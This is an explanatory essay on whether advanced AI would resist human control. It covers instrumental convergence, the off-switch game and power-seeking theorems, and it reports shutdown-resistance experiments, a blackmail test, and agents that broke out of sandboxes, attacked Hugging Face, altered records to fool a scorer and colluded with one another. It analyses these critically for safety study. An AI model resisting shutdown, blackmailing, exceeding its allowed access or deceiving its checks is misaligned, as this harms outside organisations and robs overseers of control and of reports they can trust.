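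Researchers have tried to make language models harder to tamper with by removing dangerous material, such as text related to bioweapons, before training. Fortune (2025) reports that in tests with harmless stand-ins for that material, the models were less able to produce the unwanted information and did just as well on most other tasks. The method doesn't transfer well to LeCun's design, because an objective-driven machine needs a good model of a harm to predict and avoid it, and it would still have that model if its owner deleted the guardrail.

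### What working systems have shown

Tests of V-JEPA 2 and its successors show that planning with a learned world model works on simple tasks. The tests measure whether a system reached its goal, but not whether it would reject a more efficient plan that hurt someone, which is the ability that matters for LeCun's second argument.

Guardrails have a longer record in conventional engineering, where chemical plants have for decades used planners that keep temperature and pressure within set limits. Engineers can describe these processes in equations or measure them closely, and gauges show when something is going wrong. In his 2022 paper, LeCun says his proposal differs from classical control in that its world model and cost function are learned. The success of the older planners is therefore good evidence that guardrails can work on machines with a few measurable dangers, such as the factory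 and engine controllers that AMI Labs hopes to build first, but much weaker evidence that they can work on a machine that may do anything a person can do.

Superintelligent machines of this kind don't exist, so nobody has been able to test their guardrails. According to TechCentral.ie, AMI Labs said in March 2026 that world models let agents plan "while taking safety guidelines into account". But Nam reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul seven months later that robots still can't do what a ten-year-old can. Tests on today's robots can reveal faults in a guardrail, but passing them would not rule out faults that only a much stronger planner would find.

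### Fine-tuning as a guardrail

In Seoul, LeCun offered a different reassurance about language models, saying that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, 박 reports. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of good answers after it has learned to predict text. In his February reply to Bengio, LeCun had called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and only imitate people.

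The two remarks are compatible if fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer but still possible, which is roughly how LeCun has described it. In 2024 he estimated that developers could probably cover 80% of the questions people ask with fine-tuning, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep rewording the request until it falls outside that 80%. Fortune adds that people can undo fine-tuning more easily than safeguards built in from the start.

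His Seoul remark also concerns answers, while worries about control are mostly about agents. Developers now train agents by rewarding them for completed tasks, so it is no longer quite true that systems built on language models have no objectives. But no engineer has written those objectives down in a form that people can read, weigh and change. LeCun's design would at least include an objective written that way.

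For the moment, he can rely on his view that language models aren't clever enough to take over, whatever they say or do. If he is wrong and a company builds a superintelligence from language models, his argument from design won't apply to it, and by his own account it will be intrinsically unsafe.

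## Would a machine resist control without a wish to dominate?

A machine might resist shutdown without fear or ambition, because it can't finish its task once it is off. LeCun expects machines to take orders because nothing has bred into them an urge to dominate, but people do plenty of things they have no urge to do. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filling in a tax return, which keeps people out of trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

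### From a chess robot to a cup of coffee

Omohundro (2008) made an early version of this argument about a chess-playing robot. He claimed that unless designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources whatever the danger to others. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic: a robot can't play chess when it is off, so a robot that aims to play good chess should try to stay on.

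An ordinary chess program doesn't resist control. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Responsible Intelligent Systems, explains that the program's goal has meaning only on the board, and that guarding the power cable isn't one of the moves available to it. That is right about chess programs, but an agent that can run commands on its own computer has many more options, and one may be to delete the script that shuts it down.

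Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, generalized the argument. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate aims would help an agent reach almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include survival, better reasoning, better technology, more resources and preserving its current goals. He considers the last of these more basic than survival for software that can copy itself. An agent whose goal is to book the cheapest flights has a reason to stop an engineer from making it care about comfort, because it would then book fewer of the cheapest flights.

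A modest goal may not remove these incentives. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that must make exactly 32 paperclips. It could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, provided that checking had no downside and it had no more useful action to take. He adds that the thesis is weaker for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources or that faces equally powerful rivals, since it may not find expansion worthwhile.

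In the best-known version of this argument, Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else counts. There is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.99 on average and pressing it is worth 1, so the robot's best plan includes pressing it.

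### The exchange of 2019

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. A commenter complained that LeCun had never addressed instrumental goals. Russell added the coffee example, and Bengio asked LeCun to respond to it.

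LeCun said he understood the argument and gave five replies. First, the robot would have no interest in surviving once it had delivered the coffee. Second, designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. Third, they would have to be incompetent to leave themselves no way to add more safeguards. Fourth, even a very clever machine could be physically attacked. Fifth, a second machine designed only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

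The first reply works for a robot fetching coffee but not for a machine that runs a power grid, because that task never ends. The last reply is a large generalisation, since a guard has to be ready for whatever plan the other machine finds. LeCun's reply about safeguards is stronger. In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button lowers the value of that plan to 0.98, and the robot leaves the person alone. But somebody has to think of the button first, and his guardrails face the same difficulty in general.

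Zador questioned whether disabling people was the best plan for a robot. People would retaliate, he said, and a robot too strong to fear them would have endless other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody could switch off. The threat of retaliation gives a weak machine a good reason to behave, but that reason weakens as the machine gets stronger.

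LeCun compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people, suggesting that no one would leave out the brakes. He also said that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. That is true of Russell's robot, which gains only the equivalent of a hundredth of a cup of coffee by pressing the button. But the robot still presses it, because it has no reason not to.

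Russell replied that companies build machines with badly chosen objectives all the time, such as social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped doing that years before. Russell took this as proof that Facebook had started with the wrong objective. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing bad effects and correcting them.

By the end they had narrowed the dispute. LeCun suggested they might agree that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so when harm appears. He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Bengio ended the exchange by writing that more powerful agents can exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more damage, which leaves little time to react.

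Nobody in the exchange took up Bostrom's point about goals, although it bears directly on LeCun's "somehow". A capable agent with a reason to protect its current goals may make them unmodifiable itself. LeCun's remedy works only if the machine lets people change its objective, and he can't assume it will when its only objective is the one they want to change.

### Counting the goals

Alexander Turner of Oregon State University thought the debaters had missed the main question. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, which he wrote as TurnTrout, he said they should have argued about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine would learn to seek it. He had already worked on the first question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). That paper used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent's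 actions affect which state it enters next and each state gives it a reward. A goal in this model is a list of rewards, one for each state.

Suppose a robot can either let its operator switch it off or stay on and then choose to tend a garden, sort post or paint fences for ever. These are four possible end states, and the robot's reward depends only on which one it reaches. If the four rewards are drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest. Staying on is therefore best for three goals in four. If staying on gives the robot a choice of n end states, the share is n/(n + 1), or 99% when n is 99.

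The proof doesn't need random goals. A robot with rewards of 9 for being off, 5 for the garden, 2 for the post and 1 for the fences would let people switch it off. But there are 24 ways to assign those four rewards to the four end states. Six give the 9 to being off, and the other 18 give it to something the robot can do only if it stays on. The count is the same for any four different numbers.

Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could obtain across many possible goals, so an agent can have power without controlling anyone. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a robot that is switched off has a power of 0.5, while one about to choose the best of three end states has a power of 0.75. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities, so most scoring rules would favour staying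 alive.

The paper's theorems cover agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe, but real systems rarely choose perfectly. The paper conjectures that agents that choose perfectly would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but says there is no formal understanding yet of when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

### What the count leaves out

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on how end states are counted. It replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If the robot in the example could retire to ten such states instead of one, there would be 13 end states, and staying at work would be best for only 3/13 of goals, or 23%, even though the choice between working and doing nothing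 useful would have hardly changed. If most machines would choose Dreamland, their designers could easily solve the problem by providing it. If a sensible machine would treat all ten states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what it would do.

Training doesn't draw goals at random either, because developers select for behaviour they like. If nine training runs in ten produced a machine that accepted being stopped, one in ten would produce a machine that resisted, whatever share of all conceivable goals favoured resistance. That share is the estimate to use when nothing is known about how the machine got its goal. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

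Turner has since warned against drawing conclusions about trained agents from perfect ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports his argument that trained systems do not optimise reward. A child praised for washing up may grow into an adult who does it out of habit, with no thought of praise. In the same way, rewards shape a network's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming its goal. LeCun made a similar point in 2019, when he wrote that the AI systems of the day carried out what they had learned "with no regards to the objective".

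However, Turner's later theory doesn't require a machine to always choose perfectly. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* describes a related theorem by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that covers a broad class of decision-makers that designers can direct toward different goals. According to *The Veto Variable*, whether today's leading models internally treat shutdown as a loss is still an open empirical question.

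The warning applies least to LeCun's design, because an objective-driven machine uses its objective every time it plans. That makes it closer to the agents in the theorems than a language model is. LeCun has to argue that the guardrails will make resisting shutdown a bad plan, since he can't say that the machine doesn't optimise anything.

Thorstad also objects to the step from "power would help" to "the machine will seek power". Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The pessimists' argument requires a machine that cares so little about people that it would accept their permanent loss of power to achieve its goal. He cites *Instrumental Convergence?*, in which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis. Gallow found that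 superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argued that disempowering people might close off some options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

Thorstad's bank example shows that other values can outweigh an instrumental reason, but not that a machine would have such values. Developers would have to make sure it acquired the kind of scruples Thorstad already has.

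### The off-switch game

In 2019 Bengio said he liked Russell's approach, which was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, had shown how this uncertainty could give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper, a robot's goal is to do whatever is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human allow it or press the switch.

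Suppose it thinks the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Its options are worth:

act at once: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

switch itself off: 0

defer to the human: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Deferring is best because the human knows the true value, and so allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot keeps the switch working because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks, not because a rule protects the switch.

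That reason disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. If that value is +1, acting and deferring are both worth 1, and the slightest drawback to asking makes acting the better choice. People also make mistakes. In the fourth column below, the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | Best choice with the erring human |
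|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.46 | defer |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.79 | defer |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.889 | act |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | act |

With these numbers, the robot should bypass the human once it is more than about 95% sure. If it is right, the human is better off. But a robot that has confidently misread what people want will make the same calculation and bypass them when they most need the switch.

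Designers can't simply make the robot doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful. A machine that learns about people will also tend to become surer of what they want, so its reason to defer may shrink as it gets better at its job.

### Goals that nobody chose

The off-switch game assumes a machine that already wants what is good for the human. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods can't be relied on to produce one. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until it performs well, rather than writing a goal into it, and the network keeps whatever inner tendencies produced the good performance. The book compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar fed their ancestors.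 People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste without providing nourishment. A trained machine could likewise end up with wants that matched its developers' wishes in training but diverge from them once it has the power to satisfy those wants differently. The argument then relies on instrumental convergence, because a superintelligence with almost any such wants could use the resources people live on and would have a reason to stop them from interfering.

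One small example of the first step is an agent Thorstad describes, which researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also picked up a goal of collecting keys, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

He aims his replies at a similar argument by Joe Carlsmith and others, but they apply to the book too. One reply is that misalignment can be too slight to cause a catastrophe. A machine that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't kill anyone. To cause a catastrophe, a machine must care far too little about people losing power, or want something else so much that it outweighs their loss. Showing that training is imprecise doesn't show that its errors are that large.

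Another reply is that the examples come from very simple systems. A language model, by contrast, has learned from text about nearly everything people care about. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because experiments on people are the fastest way to cure cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do that if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It said no and gave the right moral reasons.

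This shows that the model understood what people would object to, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny. They doubt that a machine that understands human values will act on them. One answer in a chat is weak evidence that it will, just as a job applicant's answer about honesty is weak evidence that the applicant is honest. Models would provide much stronger evidence by acting on the right reasons when they had tools, a long task and something to gain from ignoring those reasons. Developers can't assume that models will do this, because some systems have tried to avoid shutdown in experiments.

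The comparison with evolution also leaves out developers' ability to test a model, retrain it and discard versions they dislike. No one examined people's motives as they evolved or tried again after a bad result. Developers are more like dog breeders, who have produced many obedient animals. Pessimists can answer that breeders have never had to control a dog smarter than they are. Amadori and colleagues describe the extinction camp's core thesis as the claim that people are not on track to develop ways of controlling superintelligence before it arrives. That is a forecast about the speed of research, and better methods could prove it wrong.

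### A machine with no goals

Bengio would avoid the problem by building AI without goals. In a 2026 talk in New Delhi, he described "Scientist AI", which would understand and predict the world without having goals or intentions of its own, according to a summary in *India AI Impact Summit 2026: Research Symposium on AI and Its Impact*. Russell's robot resists shutdown because it can't deliver coffee when it is off, but a system that isn't trying to achieve anything would have no such reason to resist.

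Such a system could still be useful. A doctor could ask it which of two drugs is more likely to help a patient. A company could have it estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. The system making the estimate would have no task of its own that it could finish sooner by letting a dangerous action through.

Keeping goals out would be harder once the predictor was in use. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to make the most money and then carries it out. The program and predictor together would pursue a goal, even though the predictor alone doesn't. If staying on helps to make money, the predictor may correctly output a way to stay on. Training would also have to reward accuracy alone. If it rewarded forecasts that came true, the system might learn to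 make forecasts that cause people to fulfil them.

Machines with goals are also in demand. LeCun wants them because he thinks people can choose the goals well, and customers want machines that finish jobs. In the 2019 exchange, Richard Mallah warned that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Scientist AI doesn't remove those incentives, so it would protect people only if companies chose to check their agents with it or governments required them to.

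### Which steps are proved

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| Staying on is the best plan for most goals | Proved for perfect agents in simple models, if every arrangement of rewards counts equally |
| A trained machine will learn to resist shutdown | Plausible, but depends on what training makes it seek |
| It will go as far as disempowering people | Unproved; depends on what else it values and what it is able to do |
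| A machine unsure of what people want will leave its off switch alone | Proved in a simple game, if it wants what they want and they rarely err |
| Developers can build a machine that wants what people want | Open |
| A pure predictor has no reason of its own to resist | Follows from having no goals; whether it stays without them depends on training and use |

LeCun is right that a machine would not necessarily resist control, and Russell is right that it could do so without an urge to dominate. The strength of its reason to resist would depend largely on its developers' choices. A machine that does short tasks, counts harm to people as a cost and is uncertain what they want has little to gain from avoiding shutdown. A machine with one fixed objective and a job that never ends has much more to gain, and companies are now building agents to do long jobs without supervision.

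## What have tests and incidents shown about control?

Theory doesn't settle whether a trained machine will let people stop it, but researchers can give today's models a task, interrupt it and see what they do, changing one instruction at a time. Two such experiments became well known in 2025. Incidents also provide evidence of what agents have done when nobody was watching. In 2026, AI companies had to explain why their agents had attacked real organisations during tests.

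### Interrupting a list of maths problems

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a notice that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

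Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had been told to finish the list and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt them. The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Adding that it should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers wrote that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

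Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried clearer wording on three leading models. All resistance disappeared when they told the models they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that. More probably, the models had resisted because two of their instructions conflicted and they usually followed the one about the maths.

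This explanation isn't entirely reassuring. Russell's coffee robot has no wish to survive either, and resists being switched off only because it couldn't then finish its task. Someone who needs to stop an agent in an emergency may not have time to find the wording that works. Low rates also matter when companies run many agents. If 10,000 agents each had a 2% chance of ignoring a shutdown request, about 200 would keep working.

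### The blackmail experiment

In its study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 a set of fictional emails. The model could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The experiment shows that a model can choose a seriously harmful way to avoid being shut down. It is weak evidence of how often a model would do so in real use, because the emails supplied both a motive for blackmail and the means. The cognitive scientist Christopher Summerfield and others have objected that studies of this kind rely on anecdotes and contrived scenarios.

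Thorstad has related doubts about the maths experiment. It was a single study of a single task, and nobody would have come to harm if a model had kept going. After the researchers changed the instructions, Grok 4 accounted for most of the remaining resistance. He suggests that the other twelve models' results might even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair when models were clearly instructed to allow shutdown, but without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted in most runs.

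In 2025, critics could fairly say that nobody had seen such behaviour outside scenarios designed to produce it. The following year, agents broke limits in ordinary testing, but to complete their tasks rather than to save themselves.

### The task behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data known as a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), each agent was told to use only one specified flaw in the program and that it would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

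ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that couldn't make progress searched for other ways to get a passing score, discovered that other agents were running, and began leaving one another messages. No model had solved 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

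METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those 700 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards absent.

Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, just 6% of them used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. These figures leave out agents that cheated in other ways. But of the 533 agents METR examined that were already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Testing one agent at a time would miss this tendency to go along with others.

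### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Early reports, such as Fortune (2026) in July, said the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers in its datasets. METR concluded a month later that the agents involved, about 700 of them, mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had found a way to generate the flags within hours, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

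The agents often recognised that this was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access). METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

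At least a fifth of the agents METR studied were interested in altering the records of their own work, and about 7% made small changes to them. Their written reasoning was almost always about deceiving the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents intended to deceive people, such as innocent-looking descriptions on malicious files.

Several agents risked their own tasks, or agreed to end their runs early, so that others could learn something. One that agreed to stop early had a large budget left, although it had already concluded that its chances of passing might be close to zero. The agents did not behave as if they were trying to survive at all costs. The problem was different from self-preservation because OpenAI had given each agent one task, and the agents were now working on hundreds of other agents' tasks that nobody had assigned to them.

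METR's findings about motives are less certain than its counts. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do much of the reading. METR says the model made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

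### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

LeCun told Fortune that "rogue" agents came from leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test software (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He has also said that the agents did exactly what their operators asked. The first claim is much better supported than the second.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs of the leaks and failed to act on them. Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and by the end of the month an internal team had seen some agents reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July agents crashed a shared service by overloading it, and investigators found that the agents had taken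 administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, through a previously unknown flaw.

However, the agents did not follow OpenAI's instructions, which limited them to one flaw in one program. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

LeCun's claim is more plausible if "asked" means what the training rewarded. OpenAI searched its records and found that the models had already earned rewards for cheating during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the system where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI's training encouraged behaviour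 that its written instructions prohibited. This was a human mistake, as LeCun says, but also the kind Russell warned him about in 2019.

Others share LeCun's view that the agents had no ambitions of their own. According to Fortune, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the attack said the agent wasn't trying to break things and was fairly cautious. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, published by Social Europe, calls the episode "obedience, not rebellion" and proposes that a system has real agency only if it can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The few agents that refused to join the attack complicate this argument, though they were refusing other agents, not the people who had set their task.

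Marcus agrees in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system formed no motive of its own and was only trying to cheat on a test. He adds that the safeguards OpenAI had turned off might have prevented the attack, but he still expects more incidents because every safeguard built so far has had holes.

Others put more weight on what the agents were willing to do. The blogger thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, calls the attack a total failure of alignment training and considers that worse than the failure to contain and supervise the agents. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot".

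Hinton and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, fear something much larger, an AI takeover. Christiano defines this as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans, La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports. The agents at Hugging Face weren't attempting a takeover, but people who fear one would worry that the agents treated a limit set by people as an obstacle.

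| What METR and OpenAI found | As LeCun might read it | As a pessimist might read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI set impossible tasks, turned off safeguards and missed warnings | Better engineering would have prevented the attack | Competing companies will make such mistakes again |
| Agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and went on | Instructions to a language model are not real guardrails | The agents understood the limit and ignored it |
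| They were trying to pass a test | They had no wish for power | They didn't need one to do harm |
| No agent alerted a person | Nobody had given them that job | People can't rely on agents to report one another |
| Few tried to deceive people | They weren't hostile | The scorer was in their way, and people mostly weren't |

Both readings fit most of these facts. The second row matters most to the dispute about control. LeCun can say that his design would build the limit into the machine's objective instead of leaving it in a written instruction. That is a reasonable defence, but to make it he has to give up the claim that the agents did as they were told. He also can't rely on better sandboxes for a superintelligence, because these agents found a flaw that the engineers had missed, and a more capable machine would presumably find more.

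### Anthropic, a British institute and a German wiki

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own hacking tests. It had mistakenly left internet access open in 141,006 cases, thezvi reports. In three of those cases, its models broke into real companies that they initially treated as part of the test. One model stopped after identifying its target as real. The models in the other two cases continued, and one published a malicious software package that was downloaded 15 times.

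Three cases in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, but this rate counts only successful break-ins, not failed attacks on real companies. thezvi argues that the attempt is what matters if the model should have known the target was real. LeCun's explanation still fits these cases better than it fits the Hugging Face case, because Anthropic had told its models to hack and then mistakenly connected them to real targets. But one model noticed the mistake, which suggests that the others could have too.

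*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two more incidents. During tests by the UK's government-funded AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them for social engineering. OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and from 26 May they made some of their edits under an administrator's name. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did.

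Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person with a grudge. Still, the British case involved social engineering, which works only if someone believes a lie, so it is a reason not to generalise from METR's finding that the July agents rarely tried to deceive people. The wiki case is weaker evidence because it isn't clear why the agents impersonated the wiki's administrator.

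### How people regained control

In July, OpenAI's agents departed from the goals the company had set. They reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July. It connected that activity with Hugging Face the next day.

Hugging Face reacted faster, locking the agents out two days after they first ran their own commands on its servers on 11 July. It detected and contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

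Luck may also have helped Hugging Face shut the agents out. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. METR couldn't find out why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out, far fewer were left, and they had lost their coordinators. Some of those left noticed that their access no longer worked and decided to wait.

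Shutting the agents down was easier than noticing them. OpenAI began disabling the tests on 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, apart from one overlooked version of a related model, which it found and shut down on 29 July. But by 19 July, before the shutdown began, agents had also gained administrator control over part of the computing system that ran OpenAI's tests. They had put their effort into getting better scores, so the shutdown doesn't show what would have happened if they had put the same effort into staying on.

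OpenAI also has some evidence that it can correct the behaviour. After the attack, it built a test to measure how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. The company also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In every run OpenAI checked, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

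These are OpenAI's own results, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models. The results are plausible, since clearer instructions also made a large difference in the shutdown experiments. But new instructions don't change the underlying model, which may behave as before for anyone who runs it without them.

Cutting the rate a hundredfold also might not cut the harm a hundredfold. It would have reduced the 700 attackers to seven. One agent found the login details that opened the way into Hugging Face, and one agent was the first to run commands there. Hundreds of others then built on what these two found. Seven agents might have been enough to start the attack, though probably not to take it as far. METR thinks the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent couldn't have done alone.

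### How far the evidence reaches

None of the experiments or incidents involved a superintelligence, but the failures are better evidence about one than the successes are. They show that present training methods can produce an agent that understands a limit and crosses it to get a better score. Greater ability alone wouldn't remove that tendency, because the July agents already understood the limit. Developers would have to change what the training rewards, and OpenAI says it is working on this.

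The failures don't show how far such an agent would go. A student who cheats in an exam won't necessarily commit a violent crime to pass it. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. One agent avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it saw this as a serious ethical risk, but it kept using its stolen access. Thorstad makes the same point about the shutdown experiments. They would support the pessimists' conclusion only if a model resisted shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and none of them comes close to that situation.

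The successes depended partly on the agents' limitations. The agents overloaded a shared server, misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and, at one point, waited when their access ran out. They also wrote down their plans to cheat in plain words. Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents tried to alter the record of their actions but not the record of their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that one reason may be that OpenAI avoids training on that reasoning. If so, companies could keep this advantage by continuing to avoid such training. Nobody knows whether the advantage would last with a machine much more capable than the people reading its reasoning.

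The investigator who called the attack a warning shot added that it "might be the last one we get". That would be true if the next agents to break out hid better or did damage that people couldn't repair. OpenAI took 11 days to notice the July agents, even though they were fairly easy to spot.

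## Would there be a chance to correct mistakes?

After the July attack, engineers stopped the agents, worked out what the agents had done, and began repairing the tests and the training. LeCun expects AI to become safe through many repairs like these, as aircraft did. His critics reply that this works only if every failure leaves people alive and able to make the next repair.

### What made jets safe

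LeCun has compared AI with jet engines for years. In a BBC report carried by 21st Century Chronicle, he said that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expects the same of human-level AI. He told TIME that pessimists picture someone building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people on it without a test flight. He agrees that this would be stupid, but real airliners took decades of fine-tuning.

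TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers died during those decades. LeCun accepts that there will be some harm. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that getting AI slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and aeroplanes have.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows what this kind of repair involves. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954. Airlines stopped flying them, ships recovered wreckage from the seabed, and engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure until the metal cracked. Later airliners had stronger cabins. The method worked because each crash killed only the people on board and left evidence, and the other Comets stayed on the ground during the investigation. A machine that can make its own plans might not stay out of service while people look for the fault.

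LeCun thinks people would have plenty of warning. According to 박, he said in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear. In the BBC report, he imagined an early system about as capable as a rat, running in a data centre "with an off switch". He added that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it".

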